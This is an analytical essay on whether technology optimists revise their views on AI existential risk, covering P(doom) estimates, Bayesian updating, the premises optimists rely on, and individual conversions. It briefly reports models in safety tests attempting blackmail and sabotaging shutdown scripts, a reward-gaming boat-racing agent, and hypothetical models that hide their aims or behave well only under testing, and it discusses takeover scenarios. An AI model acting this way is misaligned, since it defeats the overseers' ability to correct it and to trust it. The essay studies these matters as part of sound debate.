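# Whether technology optimists revise their views on AI risk, and which roles connect industry with policy

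## Technology optimism, risk estimates and what counts as changing a view

Technology optimism is the expectation that new technology, left largely free to develop, will do much more good than harm. Many people who build, finance and write about artificial intelligence hold this view. Some also think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Others regard that fear as superstition. Governments have an interest in whether optimists move between these positions, because optimists run or fund many of the companies that an AI safety law would bind.

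### Two uses of the word "optimist"

The best-known statement of technology optimism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argues that everything good follows from growth, that technology is the only source of growth without a ceiling, and that free markets organise it best. He wants people to speed up technology deliberately. He says any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented a form of murder. His list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk" and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe.

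Andreessen calls all this a material philosophy with no politics, and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the next day in the *Fortune* article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer seems right about the politics, and this affects the definition, because the words "left largely free" already contain a view about what governments should do.

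In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word differently. His technology optimist expects that people can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most mental work), that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it may arrive soon. His pessimist thinks AGI is impossible. These are forecasts about what machines will be able to do, not about whether the result will be good, so someone who expected AGI within five years and expected it to kill everyone would be an optimist. Clark himself is hopeful about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, but in the same speech he calls himself "deeply afraid". Andreessen's sense of the word is the relevant one for how people judge the danger, because it concerns whether they expect good or harm.

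### Three claims that people run together

Andreessen makes three separate claims in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that a16z published in June 2023: technology does good on balance, the risk of AI itself turning on people is near zero, and regulation does more harm than good. He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He does accept that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all.

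Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, agrees with him about technology but disagrees about the risk. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls technology and economic growth "massively good for humanity" and counts any delay as a serious loss. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. But in 2024 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%. He is also open to some regulation, beginning with laws that make the users and suppliers of AI pay for the damage it does. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated a fellow optimist, Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

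A person can also believe that regulation does harm while believing neither of the other claims. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue on behalf of startups that large companies lobby for laws that keep newcomers out, which leads to capture, where a public body serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 30% could accept that whole argument. Buterin gives two more reasons that might persuade a worried person. First, SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon afterwards trained a leading model for about $6 million. Second, governments would by default exempt their own militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He offers both points as advice on writing better rules, but a reader with less faith in government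 could take them as reasons not to regulate AI at all, even if that reader also had a low opinion of technology.

Someone can think the risk of extinction from AI is low without being a technology optimist. A trade unionist, for example, might find talk of extinction absurd but expect AI to cut wages and fill politics with falsehoods, and want strict laws against both. Andreessen spends much of the a16z essay answering critics of roughly this kind. So a report that an optimist has "changed their mind about AI" is incomplete if it leaves out which claim the person gave up.

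### P(doom) and its critics

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Two people who state a P(doom) may be answering different questions. One may count only human extinction, while the other also counts a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control. Some estimates cover the next five years, others run to 2100, and others have no date. Estimates also depend on what they assume. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance otherwise. Her P(doom) is 20% assuming superintelligence is built and 10% without that assumption. She might also give one figure for the world's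 current path and a lower one that allows for governments stepping in.

These ambiguities matter because the decision to speed up AI depends on the size of the risk. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said that the benefits of faster AI plainly outweigh a one in 1,000 risk, but that going ahead would be crazy if the risk were one in two. He found a figure around 10%, which was close to his own, almost the most inconvenient one to hold because it doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Buterin agreed and compared it with COVID, which was bad enough to frighten people but mild enough that they still argued about the response.

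Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probability estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a more constructive objection. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance, which is a serious problem in a field where ignorance dominates.

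Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A fair estimate of the chance of a star on the next roll is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for a proposition Belief, which here is 1/6 because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against, which here is 4/6 because four sides have a star or might have one. The gap between the two comes from ignorance.

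For AI, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C/(C+N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert who says 25% might therefore be confident that the chance is one in four (with values of [0.25, 0.75, 0]) or know almost nothing (with values of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]). Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.001 and a concerned group at 0.25. He shows that it is mathematically possible for both groups to have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and to have differed only over the evidence against it and how much they didn't know.

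Nobody had asked those experts for triplets, so that remains only a possibility. Lohn admits that the method has problems. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, their combined Belief can be 3%, 4.2% or 32%, depending on whether the analyst treats the rest of each expert's view as confidence in safety or as ignorance, and on which rule the analyst uses to combine them. Analysts also have far more practice with probabilities than with triplets. Lohn's practical advice, which is modest and easier to accept, is to keep asking for the probability and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

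Lohn's formula also means that tracking P(doom) can miss a large change in someone's views. Someone who moves from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] has learned a great deal, but their P(doom) is 25% both before and after.

### Updating in odds form

An update is a change in a person's probability for a claim after new evidence or argument. The size of a correct update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3:

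new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose testers discover that a widely used AI model is hiding its aims from its developers, and three people all judge this discovery ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Each person then multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten.

| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |
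| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 10 to 3 | about 77% |

All three reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between the person who began at 1% and the person who began at 25% grew from 24 percentage points to 68. The worried person's odds are still 33 times the sceptic's, as they were before the discovery. Judging by the percentages, an onlooker would think the sceptic had barely moved and the worried person had panicked. Much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, would bring the percentages together again, at about 91% and 99.7%.

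People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks any clever system would sometimes hide its aims, whether or not disaster follows, will put the ratio close to 1 and rightly keep the same estimate. An unchanged estimate is therefore weak evidence of a closed mind, unless the person said beforehand that such a discovery would change it.

### Four kinds of revision

People say someone has changed their view of AI risk when that person has revised a probability estimate, their tone, their preferred policy or their conduct. Any of these can change without the others.

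Showing that someone has revised a probability requires two estimates from that person for the same event, date and conditions. Buterin's estimates come close to meeting this standard. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10%, and a year later he told 80,000 Hours it was 8% or 9%. His main reason was that AI had seemed to improve less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, which made the wildest timelines look less likely. The change in odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 to 0.9, so he treated the slower year as weak evidence.

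His preferred policy, however, became more restrictive. By his own account, his 2023 essay on the subject offered no specific strategy for slowing dangerous AI. Critics from the AI safety community replied that superintelligence might be only six years off, too soon for defensive technology to mature, and he found this the most compelling objection he had received. In *d/acc* he responded by proposing legal liability first. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support creating the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He was describing what he would support if risk were high and timelines short, and he didn't say that he now believed they were. Still, he was spelling out a possible pause even though the last probability he had given was a lower one, and a record of his P(doom) alone would miss that change.

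A change in tone is the easiest kind to observe and probably the least informative. Identifying one requires comparing how a person describes the danger, and the people who worry about it, to similar audiences at different times. In June 2023 Andreessen likened the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult. His tone was slightly milder in the manifesto four months later, where he wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, though "existential risk" was first on his list of bad ideas.

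Conduct means what people do at some personal sacrifice, such as funding companies or politicians, holding back products, or leaving jobs. In the a16z essay, Andreessen tells readers to watch the actions of people who warn about AI while building it. Readers can apply the same test to him. Andreessen and Horowitz promise to support politicians who support startups and to oppose those who don't, so a change of view at their firm should appear in its political spending. But conduct has many causes. A company may delay a model because a large customer insisted, and a frightened engineer may keep building because rivals would build it anyway. A change in conduct is therefore weak evidence about someone's risk estimate unless they also state a reason for it.

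### Where intermediaries come in

An intermediary is a person or organisation that carries knowledge, proposals or trust between AI companies and government. A safety measure is a concrete step meant to reduce AI risk, such as outside testing or a legal duty. A government may adopt one because enough people have come to think the danger is real, or because someone has put the measure in a form acceptable to people who still think it isn't. Intermediaries therefore belong to the same subject as changes of mind. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), written in reply to Andreessen's manifesto, suggests how a measure can win support from people who disagree about the danger. Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the essay was praised both by people who wanted to speed AI up and by people who wanted to slow it down. Buterin explained that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI would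 kill everyone and the fear that a body powerful enough to prevent this would become a tyranny nobody could escape. Matt Clifford, who had co-led Britain's first AI Safety Summit and co-founded the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, took up the essay's idea of defensive technology, and the incubator opened a programme for companies that build it. Andreessen had already called for AI in cyberdefence and biological defence in June 2023, in the same essay that dismissed killer AI as a category error. A government that paid for such defences could count on support from Buterin and Andreessen without either changing his estimate of the risk.

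## The optimist's argument, premise by premise

Dean Ball, in *2023*, an essay from March 2026 with the subtitle "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", gives the most careful recent case for expecting AI to turn out well. Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and has advised the White House on AI. He doesn't doubt the technology's power. He expects AI to match or exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning inventions, such as electricity, that change nearly every kind of work. Andreessen reaches the same conclusion with fewer qualifications. Between them they rely on four premises:

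1. **Past fears about new technology were mostly exaggerated.** Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that every technology that matters, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Ball makes the related claim that technology's effect on people has been overwhelmingly good on average.
2. **AI resembles earlier technology closely enough for that record to apply.** Ball treats AI as the latest general-purpose technology, and Andreessen treats it as a tool that people own.
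3. **Faults in AI will show themselves, and people will correct them in time.** Ball expects developers to muddle through, and thinks a hostile AI would meet too many obstacles to take over the world.
4. **Restraint would cost more than it saves.** Andreessen counts the lives that a delayed AI would have saved. Ball objects to recent American government action against AI companies, which he says confirmed fears he already had in 2023.

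Premises 1 to 3 bear on how likely a catastrophe is. Premise 4 bears on what governments should do about it.

### Past fears and the survivors' record

In *The death of humanity*, a *Fortune* opinion piece, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) applies premise 1 to jobs. He recalls a decade of predictions that automation would wipe out lorry driving, radiology and translation. But American unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. He adds that carmakers came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had, and that printing replaced scribes with a much larger publishing industry. According to Messer, the people who had predicted mass unemployment began predicting extinction when the jobs did not disappear.

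Those figures are evidence against the prediction of mass unemployment by now. They have little bearing on the risk of extinction, which could follow a period of full employment. Messer also says new jobs arrive after a lag, so the three years since language models came into mass use are a short time in which to test his claim.

The Substack writer alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, replies to Ball that people remember the technologies that worked out and forget the harm others did. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. When factory workers went mad and died, the industry hired scientists to call the exposure safe, and it fought regulation for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to phase lead out only in the 1970s, after it had built up in the blood of hundreds of millions of people. Asbestos and CFCs,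 the gases that damaged the ozone layer, followed a similar course. Like Ball, alont believes technology has been overwhelmingly good for humanity, but thinks some of it worked out only because people took the risks seriously enough to regulate it. If that's right, technology's good record is partly a result of regulation, and is weaker evidence about how unregulated technology would turn out.

Extinction creates a further survivorship problem. Nobody would survive to study a technology that killed everyone, so any living historian would find no such technology in the past, whether the risks had been large or small.

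Even taken at face value, a clean record justifies less confidence than optimists draw from it. Suppose history offers 20 technologies as important as AI, none of which ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of past disasters and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. This gives the next technology a 1/22 chance of ending humanity, or about 4.5%. An optimist will object that the rule starts from complete ignorance, whereas nobody could even describe how electric light would kill everyone. That justifies a lower starting estimate, but only because we know how electric light works, and the optimist needs similar knowledge about AI.

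An optimist can also cite the example of lead, because although the damage was enormous, people found it, measured it and stopped it. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad results, and complains that panic makes the serious problems harder to confront.

A historian who wanted to find out how often fears were exaggerated would have to start from a list of warnings rather than a list of technologies, and take each warning as people stated it before anyone knew the outcome. If specific warnings from people with relevant expertise often came true, optimists should stop using premise 1 to dismiss AI researchers. People worried about AI should lower their estimates of the risk if nearly all of those warnings proved wrong.

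### Tool or agent

Andreessen's claim that killer AI is a category error holds only if AI is a tool that acts only when a person uses it. An agent chooses its own steps toward a goal. AI companies, alont argues, are trying to build agents and have already seen models try to blackmail an engineer and sabotage their own shutdown scripts in safety tests. Surveyed AI experts are divided along much the same line, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

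Premise 2 could also fail even if the technology has no agency. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world better, they gain more power both to improve it and to damage it. So a good record with weak tools may be a poor guide to powerful ones, even if they do exactly what their owners want.

Ball has a better reply than Andreessen's, because he doesn't claim that AI is ordinary. He says every general-purpose technology has changed human affairs in its own way, and none of them was normal. He defends the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and takes their paper *AI as Normal Technology* to mean that AI will follow the usual pattern of invention and gradual adoption, with people influencing the result. He rejects comparisons with a new species or a nuclear bomb, which imply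 that a model would one day change the world merely by existing, too quickly for anyone to influence what happened. An AI could be an agent and still be adopted gradually and remain open to human influence, just as companies are agents of a kind and governments regulate them.

But one case in Ball's own history is awkward for the optimist's argument. He points out that language emerged without anyone designing it, and that the people who had it quickly conquered the people who didn't. He also writes that with AI it is as though human knowledge were gaining the ability to act. A pessimist could accept all of this and wonder whether humans will be the ones conquered this time.

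Staged tests should weaken a believer's confidence in premise 2 only slightly, because the testers set up the situation to see what the model would do. Agents pursuing aims nobody gave them while doing ordinary work would be stronger evidence, and several incidents in 2026 raised that possibility. The strongest evidence against Ball would be harm that spreads before any company or agency has decided to adopt the system that caused it, since his argument depends on people having that choice. Pessimists should worry less if agents become far more capable and still keep to the tasks people set them.

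### Whether faults appear in time

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks extinction scenarios are implausible, gave a clear version of premise 3 on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks down his argument. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, beginning with systems about as clever as a cat, while people add guardrails at each stage. Engineers made jet engines safe this way, by refining designs over decades.

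Ball also sees a commercial reason for optimism. According to alont, he compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags. An AI that does what people intend is a better product, so companies will work on alignment even if nobody forces them to.

This kind of correction works only under one condition:

time to notice the fault + time to fix it < time until the damage is permanent

Leaded petrol met the condition for humanity as a whole, though not for the people it poisoned, because the harm built up over decades and the petrol could not stop people from banning it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a fault that nobody noticed until it did its damage. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed an unknown number of people and seriously exposed more than a thousand. The designers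 could still correct their next bomb. A capable enough AI could stop its makers from trying again, and they might not know beforehand which model had reached that point. According to alont, this is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, means when he says people must get alignment right on the first try.

Ball thinks it's unreasonable to demand success on the first try, because he doesn't think a misaligned superintelligence could take over even if it wanted to. In the passage that alont quotes, he lists four obstacles. The AI would need capital. It would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence couldn't predict. It would need hidden knowledge, such as the chipmaking expertise that only employees of the Taiwanese company TSMC have. And it would keep running into procedures with human oversight. Ball says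 his high confidence comes from "the combination of them" rather than any single obstacle.

Ball's point about complexity draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them and watch. Ball adds a thought experiment in which Aristotle raises a baby certain to grow into a genius. However clever the child was, it would never reinvent modern science, because it would lack the accumulated knowledge.

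Critics mostly accept that intelligence has limits, but think an AI could be dangerous with less of it than Ball assumes. The reply *what if superintelligence is just weak* argues that an AI need only be better than people, and one commenter there adds that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction. Complexity doesn't protect people much if an AI can steer a system without predicting it. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball in the parts of the table where its path is manageable. As for secrets, alont says people leak them, and cites nine TSMC engineers caught in 2025 photographing confidential process diagrams.

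alont thinks that believing things will probably be fine is no basis for policy when human survival is at stake. Ball's own forecast partly supports that worry. According to *what if superintelligence is just weak*, he imagines a future in which much of America's critical infrastructure relies so heavily on AI that life without it is hard to picture. Companies that build AI into their infrastructure would themselves remove the obstacles he cites, by giving it money, access and inside knowledge, and by leaving fewer people to check its work.

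Speed is the other difficulty. By alont's figures, 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of work in a day. An optimist can answer with Wolfram's point, since years of thought don't replace an experiment that takes a year to run. Gradual progress would also help. Another commenter on the reply to Ball explains that if dangerous abilities appear 20 years before overwhelming ones, people have 20 years to work things out.

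So a believer in premise 3 should watch how long serious faults go unnoticed after release, and whether the fixes still work in more capable models. Evidence that models behave well only when they detect a test should count heavily, because it would mean faults don't become apparent. Such evidence would also weaken Ball's commercial argument. Customers can see whether a model follows instructions, alont argues, but nobody can yet prove that it shares their aims when no one is watching.

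### The price of delay

Simple arithmetic puts a limit on Andreessen's argument about lost lives. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75%. Suppose AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is far more than anyone can reasonably expect. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 points. If AI would prevent only 5% of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.04 points.

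This leaves out the other benefits of AI, which favour speed, and future generations, who would gain from both the benefits and survival. It still shows how much premise 4 depends on the other three. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% can't expect any delay to cut it by 0.75 percentage points. To favour a year's delay, Buterin, who puts the risk at 8% or 9%, would have to believe that it removed just under a tenth of that risk, even on the extreme assumption that AI would end all death.

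The optimist's best reply is that delay may not reduce the risk. If one country pauses, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. Restraint also has drawbacks that don't show up in a count of lives. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, objects to laws that limit which AI systems people may develop and who may develop them. Truong and colleagues mention nuclear power as a case where society arguably mishandled a public argument about risk and ended up with too little nuclear energy, too much fossil fuel and faster global warming.

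Nuclear power is a good example for the optimist, because the harm from restraint was real and easy to overlook. But it only supports weighing both risks, and doesn't show that restraint usually does more harm than going ahead. Someone could also reject a long pause and still accept a month of outside testing, which on the extreme assumption needs to cut the risk by only about 0.06 points to be worthwhile. Believers in premise 4 should reconsider if there is evidence that developers used earlier delays to find and fix serious faults without losing their lead to careless rivals, and their critics should reconsider if there is evidence that those delays achieved nothing.

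### What podcast guests disagree about

Truong and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of premise divide optimists from pessimists. They collected transcripts of 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to April 2025, with 408 speakers. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately extracted the speakers' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the arguments needed. A third model, GPT-4.1, combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement.

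This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of the 82 on existential risk, 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and the models found a disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

The researchers found that people disagreed about existential risk because optimists tended to think engineers can determine how an advanced AI behaves, while pessimists tended to think it will develop properties its designers can't anticipate. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives one reason for the pessimists' view, which is that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. On employment, speakers disagreed mainly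 about whether earlier technological change is a guide to AI, which is premise 2 applied to jobs. Moral values explained little of either disagreement.

An expanded analysis by the same team covered 7,477 opposed pairs on existential risk. The table compares each kind of premise's share of the roots with the share the team would expect if roots simply followed how often speakers used that kind of premise.

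| Kind of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgement | 11% | 17% |
| Definition | 4% | 5% |

The result on values needs some caution because, in the original analysis, speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated. Language models filled them in, sometimes with truisms such as "the destruction of humanity is bad", which could make people with different values look alike. But the method did find disputes over values elsewhere. In the enlarged analysis, value judgements made up 30% of the roots in arguments about AI and social relationships.

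The specific cruxes are less certain than the broad pattern. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, believes that nobody can control a superintelligence. The original analysis traced his disagreement with LeCun to one question, whether people can control AI through design. The enlarged analysis traced it to three: whether AI will improve gradually enough for guardrails to keep up, whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones, and whether society's past success with countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

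Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk yield no testable predictions and are self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI might escape. Andreessen's objection suggests that evidence could persuade him only if people worried about existential risk said in advance what they expected to see, and by when, so that a later incident could count for or against them.

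A podcast sample can show which reasons prominent people give in public to a host who invited them, but not how common those reasons are among optimists generally. Over 60% of the speakers on AI risk were academics or technology executives, about 88% were men, and few came from public policy. The count of 1,072 disagreements also exaggerates the amount of evidence, since all the pairs come from the same 69 conclusions. Truong and colleagues make no claim about whether speakers were sincere or how their differences arose, so resolving a root disagreement might not change anyone's mind.

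### Why a large shock can produce a small revision

Suppose an optimist thinks a catastrophe requires three steps. AI must become an agent that people don't control, people must fail to correct it in time, and the AI must overcome the remaining obstacles to taking over. She gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the steps before it have happened, and multiplies the three chances. Then an incident persuades her that uncontrolled agents are very likely.

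| | Uncontrolled agent | No correction in time | Obstacles overcome | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| She revises the first step | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| She also revises the second | 90% | 50% | 10% | 4.5% |
| She revises all three | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

In the second row, she has almost reversed her view of what AI is, but she still puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. She has given up premise 2 and kept premise 3. Ball's argument has this structure. His confidence rests on several obstacles together, so an AI that proved able to raise money would still face the others.

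The structure is reasonable, but it can lead an optimist to discount evidence that ought to worry her, because the steps are connected. If the incident involved an agent that hid what it was doing, she should also doubt that people will notice faults in time, and an agent that can deceive its developers may be able to get past other human checks. She should review the later steps before settling on 0.9%. She may have good reasons to leave them unchanged, for instance if the developers caught the agent within minutes and the fix worked on their next model.

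Premise 4 could hold even in the last row of the table. At 22.5%, she might still oppose a pause because she expects less careful developers to ignore it, and support outside testing because it takes only a few weeks.

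## People who changed their minds, and people who did not

The optimist who changes her mind about what AI is but still puts the chance of catastrophe below 1% is a made-up example. Real people who write about changing their minds rarely give numbers, and their titles can mislead readers about which belief changed.

### Optimists who became more worried

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argued in early 2023 that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, would not destroy the human race because they could only talk. To kill everyone, they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone to make a weapon such as a virus. In February 2026, he wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had become much more worried about AI killing people. He had missed that computer code is also a language, and one that machines can learn easily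 because they can check whether the code works. LLMs now write whole programs with little human help.

Smith now fears that AI could cause starvation. Almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. An AI could then stop the machines with a malicious update, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. He also suspects that fewer people will become good at coding, which would leave fewer who could repair the damage. Estimating the probability of this would also require knowing why an AI would do it. In 2023 Smith had listed six ways the human race could die quickly, from nuclear war to killer robots, and this was not among them. Finding a missed route to disaster should raise someone's estimate of the risk by more than the chance of that route alone, because it suggests there may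 be others.

He raised his estimate of AI risk after learning something about what LLMs can do, though he gave no figure. His views changed less than his readers thought. They had noticed a gloomier tone, which he put down partly to a bad mood because his rabbit was sick. He had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity one day. He still thinks that an AI able to control the physical world would prefer peaceful coexistence to genocide, and that robots are too crude for an uprising soon.

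The programmer Fernando Borretti revised more of his beliefs. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern, and groups the changes under economics, alignment, control and stagnation. On economics, he had assumed there would be some demand for his work after AGI, because machines took over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 and people became richer. He changed his mind by thinking through a case in which AI doesn't resemble earlier technology. If AI is smarter, faster and cheaper than people at everything, he now thinks there may be no demand for his work. He also asks why a state would then pay a basic income, as many people expect, to people with no economic or political power. People whose work nobody needs couldn't resist a government by striking, as truck drivers can.

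He cites evidence for his view on alignment. He had hoped it would turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem, partly because early chatbots could explain human morality well and their failures were small. He says that since about 2024, developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. He thinks this has made models harder to understand and worse aligned, and that serious incidents have become more common.

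Borretti's change of mind about control rests on weaker evidence. He used to assume that people would want to stay in charge of AI. He now expects them to hand over power willingly, because AI will seem so knowledgeable and personable that deferring to it looks sensible. He bases this on many small observations, including AI-written blog posts and newspaper articles, programmers who talk only about prompts, and people who treat ChatGPT as an oracle. Small pieces of evidence can add up to a large update, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of twenty observations is 1.1 times as likely if people will hand over control as if they won't. Together they multiply the odds by about 6.7, raising a 5% probability to 26%. If all twenty have the same cause, for instance that AI saves people time, they count as roughly one observation, and 5% becomes 5.5%. Borretti's examples look closer to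 the second case, since people give dull work to any machine that can do it.

Jack Clark said in an October 2025 speech that he had come to his view of AI reluctantly. He had been a sceptical technology journalist, but a decade of watching AI improve whenever developers gave it more computing power wore down his doubts. He changed his mind about AI's capability, but his fear predated the speech. He was already "a little frightened" when he worked at OpenAI in the years of GPT-1 and GPT-2. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had published an early example of the problem that worries him. An AI that OpenAI was training to play a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same high-scoring barrel, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race.

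By 2025 Clark had new reasons for concern. Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. He decided to speak openly and urged the public to make AI companies publish what they know about misaligned systems. The speech was therefore mostly a change in tone, since he had been worried for years. His conduct reveals less about his views, because he still helps run a company that builds these systems. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused him of spreading fear to capture the regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark was sincere, but also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who believes that Anthropic's staff are truly worried and calls the company hypocritical for that reason.

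### Conversions that are hard to classify

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that improves itself without limits, and that he said society should refuse a "handover" to AI. Days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than this problem, so AI will probably automate that research.

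It isn't clear that Wang revised anything. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him dating an earlier shock to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics contest, but that shock was about AI's capability. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added the day after his warning that leaders of other AI companies had already said much of it, and that his own point was that the path was not inevitable. If his conduct changed, it changed before his tone, since he says Meta had already delayed its Muse model for months and signed an industry accord.

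Wang also did not commit Meta to anything new. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noticed that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to step in. The warning is a change in tone at most. It would count as a revision of his risk estimate if an earlier statement turned up in which he called loss of control unlikely.

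Roger Bate changed his mind about governments rather than about the technology. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, he recalls that before Covid he expected AI to follow railways and electricity, which people feared and then got used to. The pandemic shook that confidence "not because technology failed, but because institutions did". He believes officials imposed extreme measures based on worst-case models and rarely admitted their mistakes. He fears that governments will use talk of AI catastrophe to justify permanent emergency powers over computing and research. He adds that private companies, unlike governments, at least face lawsuits and competitors.

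Losing his optimism therefore moved Bate closer to Andreessen on regulation. He revised his trust in public institutions, and with it his preferred policy, but gave no new estimate of what AI might do. He is not an example of an optimist who came to fear AI, though the title of his piece could suggest it. The lawsuits he trusts also could not address human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

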